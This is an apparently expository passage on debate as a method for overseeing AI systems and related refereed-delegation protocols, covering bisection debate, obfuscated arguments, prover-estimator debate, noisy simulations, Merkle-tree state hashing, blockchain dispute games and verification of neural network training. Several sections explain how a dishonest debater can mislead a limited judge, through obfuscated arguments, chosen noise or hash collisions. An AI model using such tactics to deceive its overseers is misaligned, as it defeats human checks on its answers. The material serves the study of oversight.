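To be sure of winning the bisection debate, an honest debater has to know the machine's true configuration at every midpoint. Irving and colleagues gave their debaters unlimited computing power, so they could compute all of these configurations. A real debater has limited computing power, and whether it can compute them depends mainly on the length of the run.

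### What honest play costs

Bob starts by running the machine for all T steps to learn the right answer. When Alice names her first midpoint, he runs the machine again from the start for T/2 steps and compares the result with hers. Whichever half he picks, he knows the true configuration at its left end, so he can find the next midpoint in T/4 steps, the one after that in T/8, and so on. In total he computes

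T + T/2 + T/4 + … + 1 = 2T − 1

steps. He has to remember the configuration at the left end, the one he is working on and a step counter, which takes at most about 3S bits. An honest Alice has the same costs. In the earlier eight-step example, each of them would compute 15 steps.

The table compares a run of 2^40 steps with one of 2^300, for a machine whose configurations take 320 bits and a debater who computes a billion steps a second.

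| | T = 2^40 | T = 2^300 |
|---|---|---|
| Steps an honest debater computes | about 2.2 trillion | about 4 × 10^90 |
| Time this takes | 37 minutes | about 10^74 years |
| Rounds of debate | 40 | 300 |
| Bits of midpoints the judge reads | 12,800 | 96,000 |

The theorem covers both runs, and the judge could manage either debate, since 96,000 bits is only 12 kilobytes. But for T = 2^300 the theorem describes optimal play, and nobody can play that game well because no debater could ever finish the run.

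Some machines allow shortcuts. In the eight-step example, applying the rule 5x + 3 twice gives 9x + 2, applying it four times gives x + 4, and applying it eight times gives x + 8, all mod 16. Each line of arithmetic doubles the number of steps, so 300 lines would cover 2^300 steps. But the judge could do the same arithmetic and would not need a debate. Unless PSPACE equals P, some machines with small memories have no shortcut that works in polynomial time.

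### Errors that neither debater can find

If Bob can't compute the midpoints, he has to guess which half is false. He then reaches a single false step with probability 1/T, like the judge who tossed coins. This can happen even when Bob is certain that Alice's answer is wrong, because he may not know where the error is.

Prime numbers provide an example. When we divide 2^90 by 91, the remainder is 64. If 91 were prime, the remainder would be 1, so 91 is composite, but the calculation doesn't produce a factor. Refined tests of this kind work quickly on numbers with hundreds of digits, but no published method can factor the product of two large, randomly chosen primes in polynomial time on an ordinary computer.

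Suppose Alice claims that such a product is prime. She defends this by describing a machine that tries every possible factor in order and records whether it has found one. At each midpoint she says that the machine has found none so far. Bob knows from the quick test that this claim becomes false at some point, but to pick the right half he must know whether the smaller factor lies below the midpoint. If he could always tell, he would reach the factor in about 1,000 rounds for a 2,048-bit number. An honest Bob therefore has to factor the number to win, while Alice only has to repeat the same claim.

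Barnes and Christiano's *Debate update* (2020) reported that the same thing happened when people debated physics problems. The dishonest debater could often build a long argument that both debaters knew was wrong, but neither could find the mistake. Barnes and Christiano call this an obfuscated argument.

They also give a general recipe for making one, which is easiest to see in formal logic. To defend a claim X, Alice picks a statement B that seems equally likely to be true or false. She then makes two claims:

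- If B is true, then X is true.
- If the claim above is true, then X is true.

Together, these two claims imply X. If X is true, both are true. If X is false, exactly one is false, and which one depends on whether B is true. Alice can split each claim in the same way, using a new B each time. After 40 rounds, she has about a trillion claims, one of which is false. Anyone who doesn't know which of her B statements are true has to search blindly for the false one.

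The judge can't just distrust long arguments, because honest ones can look the same as dishonest ones. Barnes and Christiano partly wrote out two honest arguments about their physics problems. Each had about 30 claims when less than half of the argument was expanded, and an error in any one of many claims could have invalidated the whole argument. A dishonest opponent can say that an honest argument like these must contain a mistake somewhere, and an honest opponent says the same about an obfuscated argument. In both cases, nearly every claim the judge checks is correct.

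They doubt that the prime-number example would defeat a debate in practice. An honest debater might persuade the judge that mistakes in the proof of a primality test are much easier to find than factors, so failing to find a mistake is stronger evidence than failing to find a factor. They could not see a similar difference in the physics arguments.

Barnes and Christiano concluded that a judge can trust an argument only if a random search would expose its flaws. The argument must be either small enough to search or robust enough to fail only when it contains many errors. Debates between polynomial-time debaters could then solve only problems in the complexity class MA, rather than all of PSPACE. MA is like NP, except that the judge may toss coins when checking the proof and has a small chance of error.

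### Doubly-efficient debate

The doubly-efficient debate of Brown-Cohen and colleagues (2023) limits the honest debater's computing time but not the dishonest one's. Their definition has three quantities: the running time of the honest strategies, the judge's running time, and the number of questions the judge puts to an outside source of human judgement. It also has two probabilities, c above 1/2 and s below 1/2:

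- If the right answer is "yes", an honest Alice wins with probability at least c against any Bob.
- If the right answer is "no", any Alice wins with probability at most s against an honest Bob.

The dishonest debater may use unlimited computing power. If nothing in the debate is random, c is 1 and s is 0. A protocol is doubly efficient if the honest debater needs only polynomial time, the judge's time is at most linear in the lengths of the input and of a question to the source, and the judge asks few questions.

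The debaters can also consult the source, which for them represents predicting what people would say. In training, two AI systems would make these predictions, while the judge would ask actual people. The definition doesn't assume that the debaters report their predictions truthfully.

These are the main results without randomness, ignoring constant factors, for a run of T steps, memory S and questions of length l.

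| Protocol | Honest debater's time | Judge's time | Questions to people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alice names midpoints | T log T | S log T | constant |
| Alice writes out the whole run | T log T | l log T | constant |
| Alice proposes a solution and writes out the check | T | l log T | constant |

The midpoint protocol is the bisection debate, and the factor log T in the debater's time comes from tracking the machine's head position. The proof changes Bob's strategy slightly. He runs the machine from the left end Alice has claimed and checks whether it reaches her midpoint, instead of comparing her midpoint with the true one. He picks the first half if it doesn't and the second half if it does, since the error must then be there. The disputed interval therefore always contains an error, even if its left end is false, and Bob's total time is still proportional to T.

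Writing out the whole run is the cross-examination described earlier, and it means the judge's work no longer depends on S. The definition also lets the judge question separate copies of a debater, which can't coordinate their answers. With language models, this only requires deleting the earlier messages before asking again.

The last protocol covers problems like those in NP. The honest debater's running time includes only checking the solution, because the theorem assumes the debater already has it.

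Brown-Cohen and colleagues give the example of an AI system that drafts a legal contract, in which one misplaced comma can cost millions. Checking the whole document might take thousands of expert judgements. If the system can write down reasoning that experts would accept if they read all of it, they need to judge only a fixed number of passages in a debate, however long the contract is.

The proof that IP = PSPACE replaces Bob with coin tosses, but this generally can't be done here because human judgement has no formula to turn into polynomials. Earlier work had shown that the equality can fail when computations may query an oracle, a source that they can question but whose workings they can't inspect.

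These protocols avoid obfuscated arguments by requiring an argument that the honest debater can go through in full. They don't help with the run of 2^300 steps, or with cases where an AI system can reach an answer quickly but any explanation a person could follow would be too long to produce. Brown-Cohen and colleagues left open whether some other kind of debate could handle such cases while keeping honest play efficient.

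### Prover-estimator debate

Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2025), in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, proposed a debate in which Bob doesn't have to find the error. He only estimates how likely each part of Alice's argument is to be true. The debate begins with Alice giving her answer and Bob giving a probability that the right answer is "yes". Each round then has four steps:

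1. Alice says whether Bob's latest probability is too high, too low or about right. She also splits the current claim into q subclaims.
2. Bob gives a probability for every combination of true and false subclaims.
3. A trusted random draw picks one combination according to Bob's probabilities. Alice gains points if the combination implies a value for the current claim that differs from Bob's earlier probability in the direction she named. She loses points if it differs in the other direction.
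4. Alice picks a subclaim, and the debate continues with Bob's probability for it.

A human judges the last subclaim, and Alice gains or loses according to how far Bob's probability was from the truth. The stakes grow each round, so Alice gains more by catching Bob late in the debate than she lost earlier.

Suppose Alice defends a run of 1,024 steps that contains one false step, and neither debater knows where it is. In each round, she splits the section under dispute in half. Bob says that the whole run is certainly wrong, that each half has a 1/2 chance of containing the error, that each quarter has a 1/4 chance, and so on. When they reach a single step, Bob says it is correct with probability 1,023/1,024. If Alice says that this is too low, she gains 1/1,024 in 1,023 cases out of 1,024 and loses 1,023/1,024 in the remaining case. Her average gain is zero, and she can't do better without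 knowing something about where the error is.

If the run is correct and Bob uses the same probabilities dishonestly, Alice gains 1/1,024 every time. The debate therefore distinguishes the two situations only by a small difference in average reward.

#### Stability

The size of the difference depends on a property called ρ-stability. Suppose Bob gets the answer to each subclaim wrong with probability at most ε, and his errors may depend on each other in any way. A decomposition is ρ-stable if such errors change the answer to the main claim with probability at most ρε.

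Suppose 8 out of 12 studies support a drug, and the claim is that more than half do. Two errors among the eight are enough to overturn the claim. If Bob always gets a random two of the eight wrong, each of those eight has an error probability of 1/4 and the claim always fails, so ρ = 4. In a proof with 12 steps that must all be correct, one error is enough. If Bob always gets one random step wrong, each step has an error probability of 1/12 and the proof always fails, so ρ = 12.

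The main theorem has two parts, where d is the number of times Alice splits a claim:

- If Alice knows the answers to all her subclaims and her decomposition is ρ-stable, she can earn at least 1/ρ^(d+1) on average against any Bob.
- For every strategy Alice might use, there is a Bob who holds her average reward to at most that amount times the fraction of questions she answers correctly, plus a small error η. Bob's computation grows in proportion to q·2^(3q)·n·d²/η², where n is the input length and each of his steps may consult Alice's own strategy.

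The limit on Alice's reward holds even if her argument is unstable. She may lose with an unstable argument that is correct, but she can't gain from a false one.

Trainers must distinguish an honest Alice's reward from a dishonest Alice's, which takes roughly ρ^d debates, where d is the number of rounds. If Bob instead picks at random among q subclaims, it takes q^d. With 12 subclaims, five rounds and ρ = 4, the first method takes about 1,000 debates and random picking takes about 250,000. The number of subclaims must stay small because Bob has to give 2^q probabilities each time, or 4,096 for 12 subclaims.

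The method does not help with halving a long run. The whole run is correct only if both halves are, so ρ is 2, equal to the number of subclaims. There are log₂ T rounds, and the formula guarantees an honest Alice an average reward of only 1/(2T), which is no better than letting Bob guess. To make η smaller than that, Bob would need computation proportional to at least T², whereas he could run the whole machine in T steps.

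#### What remains unsolved

To prove that a suitable Bob exists, Brown-Cohen and colleagues construct his probabilities in stages. They start by treating every combination of subclaims as equally likely. Whenever a test based on Alice's strategy can distinguish Bob's probabilities from the truth, they adjust the probabilities to remove the difference. They show that this process ends after a limited number of adjustments, so the resulting strategy is not too complicated. But each adjustment uses the true answers, so nobody can carry out the construction on a hard problem, and training would have to find such a Bob in some other way.

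The guarantee also concerns only Alice's average earnings over many questions. It shows which strategy earns her the most, but not that the judge reaches the right verdict in each debate. A second theorem covers the case where Alice commits to a strategy and Bob then adapts to it. If nearly all questions meet the conditions above, Alice's best strategies answer all but a small fraction of questions correctly.

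The original proof mistakenly defined stability using the conditional probability of one subclaim given the others. Lijie Chen, Jiawei Li and Zhiyang Xun found the error, and the corrected version of July 2026 uses each subclaim's overall probability instead.

Nobody knows whether another protocol could work without stability. The same paper suggests that debaters prove mathematical claims in Lean, where every step must be right, and use prover-estimator debate for claims that rest on many pieces of uncertain evidence. This would help only if the important questions fall into one of these two groups. A debater would still lose with a long, fragile argument that no proof checker can read, even if both debaters knew it was correct.

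### Simulations with random steps

So far the machine has been deterministic, but many simulations include noise, such as random collisions in a gas or unpredictable customer choices. Irving and colleagues point out that Alice can then choose noise that looks plausible at every step but leads to an extremely unlikely result.

Suppose a machine tosses a fair coin 1,024 times and counts the heads. The count is usually close to 512, with a standard deviation of 16. Alice claims that it ends at 1,024, which has a probability of 1 in 2^1,024. She says that the count at the midpoint, after 512 tosses, was 512. Bob picks a half, and Alice keeps claiming that every toss was a head. After ten rounds, the judge might have to check that the count went from 700 to 701 on the 701st toss. A fair coin lands heads half the time, so this step looks ordinary and Alice wins.

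Noise gives the machine several allowed next steps, so the debate becomes the path game, and Alice wins if any path leads to the result she claims. Her win shows the judge that 1,024 heads are possible, but the judge needed to know what usually happens.

Alice would do better to tell a smaller lie. Suppose the question is whether the count of heads exceeds 560, which happens in about 1 in 800 runs. She can claim a final count of 565 and spread the extra heads evenly over the run, so that no part of it looks strange.

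### Seeds, statistics and rival runs

One remedy is to fix the noise in advance by including a random seed in the question. The seed is a short string from which a standard program generates all the coin tosses. The machine is then deterministic, and the ordinary bisection debate works. The judge has to draw the seed, because if Alice could choose it, she would need to try only about 800 seeds to find one that gives more than 560 heads. A judge who wants to know the typical result can draw several seeds and hold a debate about each.

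This keeps the theorem intact but makes honest play harder. An expert may know that the count will be near 512 without knowing that this seed gives 519. The debaters now have to reproduce the run exactly, down to how the computer rounds its numbers. In a chaotic system, a tiny difference soon changes everything that follows. Irving and colleagues therefore think real AI systems probably could not learn to play this version.

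Bob can sometimes expose Alice's noise by pointing to a statistic. In the first half of her 1,024-toss run, the number of heads should be about 256, with a standard deviation of 11. Alice's 512 heads are more than 22 standard deviations too many, so the judge can see that this is not a random fluctuation. But Bob needs a statistic whose normal range the judge understands. In a chaotic simulation, the noise that leads to a rare outcome may have ordinary averages and no visible pattern. Irving and colleagues do not believe that a revealing statistic always exists.

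Bob can also present a run of his own. If Alice shows a run of 1,024 coin tosses that all land heads, and Bob shows one with 509 heads, each step of both runs is plausible, so the judge learns that a single run does not settle the question. But a dishonest Bob can do the same to an honest Alice by answering her run of 509 heads with one that is all heads. The judge cannot choose the more probable sequence, because every sequence of 1,024 fair tosses has the same probability. A run with 509 heads is more typical only because vastly more sequences have about that many.

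The debaters could instead debate the probability itself, much as they counted primes. Suppose Alice says that the chance of more than 560 heads is 0.9. She must then give the chance if the first toss is heads and if it is tails, and the two must average 0.9. If 0.9 is too high, at least one of these is too high as well, so Bob picks that one and they move to the next toss. After 1,024 rounds the sequence is complete, and the judge counts the heads. This debate has one round per toss, and an honest debater must be able to compute the chance of the final outcome from any point in the run. That is easy for a count of heads, but in a complicated simulation it may be the hardest part of the problem.

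### A debate that tosses its own coins

The 2023 paper by Brown-Cohen and colleagues has a protocol in which the debaters need only the probability of the next step. It takes the choice of noise away from Alice by generating the noise during the debate. This rules out halving, because Alice would have to name the state halfway through before anyone had tossed the coins that lead to it. The debaters instead go through the run from beginning to end, one bit at a time:

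1. Alice states the probability that the next bit is 1, given the earlier bits it depends on.
2. Separate copies of the two debaters each supply a random number between 0 and 1. The debaters add these and drop any whole part, so 0.9 and 0.35 give 0.25.
3. The next bit is 1 if the result is no larger than Alice's probability, and 0 otherwise.
4. Bob may stop the debate and challenge Alice's probability. The judge then samples the source many times. Alice wins if the observed frequency is close to her figure, and Bob wins if it isn't.

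If Bob never stops the debate, the last bit decides the winner. If at least one debater picks numbers uniformly at random, independently of the other's, the result of step 2 is also uniformly random, so an honest debater can prevent the other from steering it. In the coin example, Alice has to give 0.5 as the probability of heads each time, and she gets 1,024 heads only if she is lucky 1,024 times in a row.

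The source can also be human opinion. In one of the paper's examples, a researcher asks whether caffeine helps students learn and plans to review the published studies, leaving out those with clear flaws. People may disagree about which flaws are clear. Alice says that three quarters of people would call a certain study flawed. If Bob challenges this, the judge asks a sample of people, and Alice wins if the proportion who call it flawed is close enough to three quarters.

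#### Sensitivity to small errors

The judge can measure a probability only approximately, so Alice can misstate each one slightly without losing a challenge. Over T steps, changes of about 1/T in each probability can add up to a large change in the result. The theorem therefore requires the computation to be K-Lipschitz, meaning that if every probability from the source changes by at most δ, the probability of the final answer changes by less than K times δ.

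Brown-Cohen and colleagues compare two summaries of a population's yes-or-no answers, the average and whether the number of "yes" answers is odd. A small chance of error in each answer hardly affects the average, but changing any one answer flips the odd-or-even result. If 1,000 people each have a 0.1 per cent chance of being recorded wrongly, the expected change in the average is at most 0.1 percentage points, while the odd-or-even result is wrong 43 per cent of the time.

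For coin tosses, K depends on the question. If the question is whether more than 60 per cent of a long series of tosses land heads, Alice would have to misstate the probability of heads by about 10 percentage points to change the answer, so K is about 10 however long the series is. If the question is whether the number of heads is more than three standard deviations above the mean, a smaller error is enough in a longer series, and K grows in proportion to √T.

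The theorem applies when the machine answers "yes" with probability above 2/3 or below 1/3. An honest Alice wins at least 3/5 of the time in the first case, and an honest Bob does in the second. Repeating the debate and taking the majority verdict makes the result more reliable. The number of samples the judge needs is proportional to K², and an honest debater's time is proportional to K² T log T. If K grows as fast as √T, the number of samples grows as fast as the length of the run, so the debate no longer saves the judge work.

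The constants are also large. The published protocol sets d = 150K and has the judge draw 192 d² ln 100 samples after a challenge, which is about 20 million for K = 1 and 2 billion for K = 10. This number doesn't depend on T, so the protocol still saves the judge work on long enough computations, but no one could ask people that many questions. Brown-Cohen and colleagues also proved the theorem in Lean for a slightly different version of the protocol with different constants.

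The protocol resolves part of what Irving and colleagues left open, since it handles noisy computations that the debaters can write out step by step. But it has T rounds, so it cannot handle 2^100 noisy steps. For a run of that length, fixing the seed still makes the bisection debate work again in theory, but the debaters must then know exactly what the machine does with that seed.

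## Hashed states and disputes over outsourced computation

The judge may be unable to read even one configuration of a machine that both debaters can run from beginning to end. Most configurations in the earlier examples took a few hundred bits or less, but an ordinary program may use a gigabyte of memory. In a dispute over 2^40 steps of such a program, Alice would have to send 40 midpoints of a gigabyte each so that the judge could check one step.

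Instead, Alice can send a state hash, which is a short fingerprint of the configuration. A hash function such as SHA-256 turns a string of any length into 256 bits, or 32 bytes, so forty hashes take 1,280 bytes. Nobody knows how to find two different strings with the same hash.

### Merkle trees

The judge must still check the last step, which requires reading parts of the memory. If Alice hashed the gigabyte as one long string, the judge would need the whole string to confirm the value of any word in it. A Merkle tree avoids this. As Nehab and Teixeira describe it, Alice divides the machine's state, including its registers, into words and hashes each word. She then joins the hashes in pairs, hashes each pair, and repeats this until one hash is left. This root hash is the state hash.

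Suppose the memory has eight words, numbered 0 to 7, and word 5 contains 30. To prove this, Alice sends the 30 and three hashes from elsewhere in the tree. The judge, using the hash function H, computes

```
a    = H(30)
b    = H(hash of word 4, a)
c    = H(b, hash of words 6-7)
root = H(hash of words 0-3, c)
```

If the result equals the state hash, the judge accepts that word 5 contains 30. If Alice had said 80, every line would have given a different result and the root would not have matched. A gigabyte contains 2^27 eight-byte words, so proving the value of one word takes 27 hashes, or 864 bytes.

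### Checking the last step

Suppose the bisection has narrowed the dispute to one step of the eight-word machine. The judge has a state hash from before the step and Alice's state hash for after it. Word 0 says where the next instruction is, and the step reads or writes memory six times:

| Access | Contents |
|---|---|
| read word 0 | 2, so the next instruction is in word 2 |
| read word 2 | "add word 6 to word 5" |
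| read word 6 | 7 |
| read word 5 | 30 |
| write word 5 | 37 replaces 30 |
| write word 0 | 3 replaces 2 |

Alice supplies the old value and the neighbouring hashes for each access. For a read, the judge recomputes the root as above and compares it with the current state hash. For the write to word 5, the judge confirms the old value in the same way and then repeats the four lines with 37 in place of 30. The rest of the memory has not changed, so the same three hashes give the root of the new memory. The judge checks the write to word 0 against this new root and then updates the root again. Alice wins if the final root is the one she claimed.

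The judge works out from the machine's rules which word comes next and what to write, so Alice can't substitute a different instruction. The step doesn't use words 1, 3, 4 and 7, and the judge never sees them.

With a gigabyte of memory, Alice sends 162 hashes for the same six accesses, or about 5 kilobytes. The judge computes 28 hashes for each read and 56 for each write, 224 in all. With a terabyte, Alice would send about 7 kilobytes, because the number of hashes in the check grows with the logarithm of the memory size.

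The debaters have more to do, since they must hash the whole memory at every midpoint. For 40 midpoints, that is about 11 billion hashes, on top of the 2.2 trillion steps an honest debater computes anyway.

Bob uses the same strategy but compares hashes. A wrong hash counts as a false midpoint, even if Alice sent 32 random bytes that are not the hash of any configuration. He can't use the variant in which he runs the machine from Alice's claimed left end, because a hash does not reveal the configuration behind it.

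### What a collision would allow

Two different strings with the same hash are a collision. Collisions must exist, because a gigabyte of memory can have 2^(2^33) different contents and a 256-bit hash has only 2^256 possible values. The protocol assumes that nobody can find one. Kong, Peikert and colleagues (2019), in *Outsourcing Computation*, make this precise by assuming that someone who computes for t steps finds a collision in an n-bit hash with probability at most t²/2^n. For a 256-bit hash and 2^80 steps, the limit is 1 in 2^96.

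Suppose Alice finds two different contents for words 4 to 7 with the same combined hash, one with 30 in word 5 and the other with 80. She arranges for the first to be in memory when the disputed step begins, then opens the second at the final check. Every path leads to the correct root, so the judge adds 7 to 80, writes 87 and arrives at the false state hash Alice claimed. She can then continue the run from this false state to its final answer without an error in any later step.

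The PSPACE theorem allows the dishonest debater unlimited computing power, which would be enough to find a collision by trial and error. With hashes, the guarantee holds only against opponents with realistic computing power.

The debaters would not need this assumption if they could redo every long computation in a small enough memory. Williams's simulation of a T-step computation uses memory proportional to √(T log T), which is about 6.6 million bits for T = 2^40, ignoring constant factors. But the simulation may take time exponential in its memory, or about 2^6,600,000 steps. Bisecting it would then take 6.6 million rounds of 6.6 million bits each. The full transcript would be T log T bits long, and the judge would need more time to read it than to run the original machine.

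### Refereed delegation

The hashed version of the protocol comes from research on outsourcing, where a referee, who may be the client, settles disagreements between servers. Canetti, Linder and Wagaman (2026), in *Refereed Learning*, trace the idea to work in 1988 and 1997 by Uriel Feige and co-authors, who gave a weak verifier two powerful provers, one of them honest, and observed that the provers could also be seen as competitors. According to Nehab and Teixeira, the 1997 protocol by Feige and Joe Kilian settled a dispute in a logarithmic number of exchanges, but the referee needed a private channel to each prover. Hash functions later made these channels unnecessary.

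Ran Canetti, Ben Riva and Guy Rothblum, whose 2011 protocol has both sides name midpoints, called this approach refereed delegation. Their 2013 paper, *Refereed delegation of computation*, shows that the hashed protocol works for any efficiently computable function with any collision-resistant hash function. They built a prototype, Quin, for Windows programs and tested it on commercial cloud servers. The paper also gives a one-round protocol that doesn't rely on hashes, but it covers only computations that many processors working in parallel could finish very quickly. Kol and Raz (2014) independently found a similar one-round protocol, which they described as delegating work to competing clouds.

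Refereed delegation needs only one honest server, however many others lie, whereas a majority vote needs most of them to be honest. The proof is the same as for the bisection debate, but the reason to expect honest play is different. The debate theorem gives Alice and Bob opposite sides and assumes that both play as well as possible, while refereed delegation assumes that one server follows the protocol. If every server sends the same wrong answer, there is no dispute and the client accepts that answer.

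Kong and colleagues replaced the honest server with two servers that each want to maximize their earnings after computing costs. If the client only paid for matching answers, both could skip the work and send the same invented answer. Their scheme pays a modest fee when the answers match and a much larger reward to the winner of the dispute when they differ. A server that expects the other to send the invented answer therefore earns more by doing the computation and exposing it. They prove that honest computation is the only equilibrium, provided that the servers can't make binding promises to share the money. The client then only has to compare two answers, because the threat of a dispute keeps the servers honest.

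### Disputes on blockchains

Computing on a blockchain such as Ethereum is expensive because every computer that checks the chain repeats every calculation. A rollup is a system that carries out transactions elsewhere and posts a hash of the resulting state on Ethereum. In an optimistic rollup, a program on Ethereum accepts this hash unless somebody disputes it within about a week. If somebody does, the program acts as the judge.

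Arbitrum, a rollup that held about $3.4 billion of assets from Ethereum in October 2024, began with a bisection protocol much like the 2011 one. *BoLD* (Alvarez, Arneson and colleagues, 2024) describes a change that halved the number of rounds. With this change, when the challenger picks a piece of the run, it also names its own midpoints for it, and the defender becomes the challenger.

The players also need time limits. By cautious estimates, an attacker may be able to keep an honest player's moves off Ethereum for about a week in total. Each player therefore gets a chess clock with one "challenge period", a week plus a few hours for making moves. If both players use all their time, one dispute takes two challenge periods.

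A group of attackers could cause a much longer delay, because Arbitrum allowed each party only one dispute at a time. Suppose one of N dishonest parties posts a false result while the other N − 1 support the true one. The liar faces its accomplices first, and each loses on purpose, as slowly as possible. An honest party gets its turn only after all of them, which delays the result by about 2N challenge periods. Ten attackers could delay it for 20 weeks at the cost of ten stakes. Arbitrum therefore let only a fixed group of somewhat more than ten well-known parties take part.

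#### Committing to the whole run

Nehab and Teixeira prevented such deliberate losses by making each party commit to the whole run at the start. Each party builds a second Merkle tree, whose leaves are the state hashes after every step, and posts its root. Every midpoint the party names later must come with a hash path to this root, so a party that has posted the true root can no longer lie about a midpoint. Anyone who has run the machine can also take over the defence of that root, so honest parties can work together without trusting one another.

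The tree can also guide the bisection. If two roots differ, at least one pair of the hashes below them must differ, and following the leftmost difference down the tree leads to the first disputed step. Agrawal, Neu and colleagues (2022) used this in *Proofs of Proof-of-Stake with Sublinear Complexity* to let digital wallets find Ethereum's current state without downloading its history. Each leaf represents the committee that vouched for the chain during one period, and the final check is whether one committee properly signed over its role to the next. For a chain with ten years of history, their program finished nine times as fast as the existing design and transferred 1/180 as much data. The wallet must contact at least one honest source.

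Hashing the state after every step of a long run takes a lot of computation. Alvarez and colleagues give the example of a run of 2^55 steps. The parties can first commit to every 2^25th state, which takes 2^30 hashes. Once they have narrowed the dispute to one stretch of 2^25 steps, they commit to every state within it. Arbitrum's new protocol, BoLD, uses three such levels.

#### Time against money

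BoLD has been running on Arbitrum's two main chains since 12 February 2025, according to Arbitrum, and anyone can take part. The honest side contests all false claims at once, so the dispute ends within two challenge periods however many false claims there are. Arbitrum puts the longest delay at 14 days, because a dispute can start at the end of the seven-day window and last another seven days.

Fighting every claim at once costs the honest side money in proportion to the number of false claims. To discourage attackers, Arbitrum requires large deposits of 3,600 ether (Ethereum's currency) to post a result, and 555 and 79 ether to continue the dispute at the two finer levels. By Arbitrum's calculation, attackers must spend $6.46 for every dollar the defenders spend. Honest parties get their deposits back and can pool their money, but *Dave* argues that a rich enough attacker could still exhaust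 them and take everything on the chain.

Defending the true claim is cheaper in the tournament that Nehab and Teixeira designed for the rollup Cartesi. Each round eliminates half of the claims, and the honest side has only one match per round, so its costs grow with the logarithm of the number of false claims. But each round can last a week or more. Alvarez and colleagues estimate that with eight false claims the tournament could take five weeks, compared with two for BoLD. With two levels of detail it could take 16 weeks, because a single match may require a whole tournament at the finer level. Alvarez and colleagues work for Offchain Labs, the company behind BoLD, and had to fill in some details of the tournament themselves.

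Cartesi's researchers then proposed *Dave*, which has rounds much shorter than a week. An attacker can block the honest side's messages and make it miss a short round, so Dave eliminates a claim only after it has failed more times than blocking could explain. Dave therefore allows one week for blocked messages across the whole dispute, whereas the earlier tournament allowed a week in every round.

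The table gives the longest delays in challenge periods of about a week. The tournament has one level of detail.

| Protocol | Delay with N dishonest claims | Delay for N = 8 | Honest side's costs grow with |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arbitrum's first protocol | about 2N | 16 | N |
| Cartesi's tournament | 1 + log₂(1 + N), rounded up | 5 | log N |
| BoLD | 2 | 2 | N |
| *Dave* | 2 to 5 for any realistic N | 2 to 5 | log N |

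### Neural networks

A company that pays somebody else to train a neural network can't easily tell whether they did the work properly. Arun, St. Arnaud and colleagues (2025) adapted refereed delegation to this case in *Verde*. Producing a cryptographic proof that a program ran correctly takes at least 10,000 times as much computation as running the program. They estimate that their method, including the work of a second server, takes less than ten times as much as running the program.

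The machine's state is the model's weights together with the training algorithm's records. Hashing this state takes about 15 seconds for a model with eight billion parameters, so the servers save it only at intervals, for example 20 times during training. If their final results differ, the referee finds the first saved state on which they disagree. The servers rerun the training between the previous saved state and this one, saving 20 states along the way, and repeat the process until they narrow the disagreement to a single training step. In total they repeat less than 6 per cent of the training.

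One training step is still too much work for the referee. It consists of many operations, such as matrix multiplications, and the servers hash the inputs and outputs of each one. The referee finds the first operation on which these records differ. If the servers disagree about which operation comes next, the referee checks the client's description of the model. If they disagree about an input, a hash path shows where it came from. The referee carries out the operation only if the servers agree on the inputs and disagree on the output. Doing so takes about a hundredth of the computing resources needed to run the model.

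#### Rounding errors

This method assumes that two honest servers always get the same result, but different chips may not. Computers round after each operation, so the order of additions can change the sum. With three significant digits, 1,000 + 4 rounds to 1,000, and adding another 4 gives 1,000 again. Adding the two 4s first gives 8, and 1,000 + 8 rounds to 1,010. Graphics chips split a long sum among many processors, and different chips split it differently. If even the last digit of one number differs, the hashes won't match, and the referee could wrongly conclude that an honest server cheated.

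Arun and colleagues solved this with a library called RepOps that fixes the order of operations. Each entry of a matrix product is a sum, so RepOps computes many entries in parallel but adds the terms of each one in a fixed order. This increased the time to train a model with one billion parameters by 67 per cent on an A100 chip with 40 gigabytes of memory, and by 374 per cent on the T4, an older and smaller chip. The version they tested works only with 32-bit numbers and on one graphics chip at a time, whereas large models usually train on many chips and often with shorter numbers.

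In an earlier remedy by Srivastava and co-authors (2024), the servers calculate with extra digits and record how they rounded in doubtful cases. This slows training less, but the records take 18 megabytes per training step for a model with 1.5 billion parameters. It also fails if a rounding error is larger than the extra digits can absorb.

Yao, Su and colleagues (2025), in *TAO*, let the results differ slightly. They ran each model on four types of chip, measured how much the output of every operation varied, and set limits accordingly. The challenger looks for the first part of the computation whose output is outside these limits, and the dispute continues within that part. In tests on four models with 1,000 to 5,000 operations each, halving took 11 to 13 steps to reach a single operation. The challenger's computation was 0.39 to 1.24 times that of running the model once.

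At the end, the judge can check whether the error exceeds a mathematical bound on rounding errors. For language models, these bounds were 100 to 1,000 times looser than the measured limits. Yao and colleagues simulated attackers who added small errors to every operation to change the model's output. When only the mathematical bounds applied, up to 2.4 per cent of attacks on the language model Qwen3-8B succeeded. None succeeded under the measured limits, even when the limits were tripled, and none of 1,000 honest runs led to a dispute.

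Applying the measured limits, however, requires a committee to repeat the last operation and vote. The protocol then needs an honest majority on the committee rather than just one honest party. New chips or software may also produce differences outside the old limits, in which case somebody has to measure the limits again.

### Comparing two models

A client may know exactly how a neural network runs and still not know whether its answers are accurate. In *Refereed Learning*, Canetti and colleagues consider a client who must choose the more accurate of two models. They explain that existing delegation protocols don't fit this problem because they check "fully specified deterministic computations" whose input the client can read in full. Here the client can query the models but does not know their code, and there may be far too many possible queries to try them all. Finding the right answer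 to even one query may require an experiment. To check a prediction of how two proteins interact, for example, researchers may have to make the proteins and examine them under an electron microscope.

Suppose the models accept 2^40 different inputs and disagree on only 1,000 of them. A client picking inputs at random would need about a billion tries to find one disagreement. If the client has two competing provers and one is honest, it can instead count the disagreements using the halving method from the prime-counting debate. It then picks one by its position in the list, say the 412th, and asks the provers which input it is. It checks their answer by using halving again to count the disagreements before that input.

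After collecting a random sample of disagreements in this way, the client asks the provers for the correct answer to each. If they differ on any of these answers, the client needs only one experiment to learn which prover is lying, and can then use the other's answers. With high probability, the client picks a model whose error rate is at most 1 + ε times that of the better one. The number of samples grows with 1/ε², so halving ε requires about four times as many.

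The provers may have to query both models on every possible input to find all the disagreements. Canetti and colleagues prove that no general protocol with this kind of guarantee can avoid this exponential work if the provers can only query the models. If the provers can also read the models' code, the work remains exponential under standard assumptions about the hardness of problems such as 3-SAT. The work becomes manageable when the provers know something useful about the models, for example that each depends on only a few known bits of its input.

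## Human judges and arguments in ordinary language

A machine's configuration contains everything that the rest of its run depends on, so a judge who has the midpoint configuration can check the second half without knowing how the machine got there. Arguments in ordinary language have no such record. Irving and colleagues nevertheless propose bisecting long arguments in the same way. A debater states the conclusion of the first half, and the debate continues on one of the halves. An argument of 1,000 steps then becomes a tree ten levels deep, and the judge follows a single branch. For this to work, the stated conclusion must include every fact, definition and condition that the second half relies on.

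### What a midpoint has to carry

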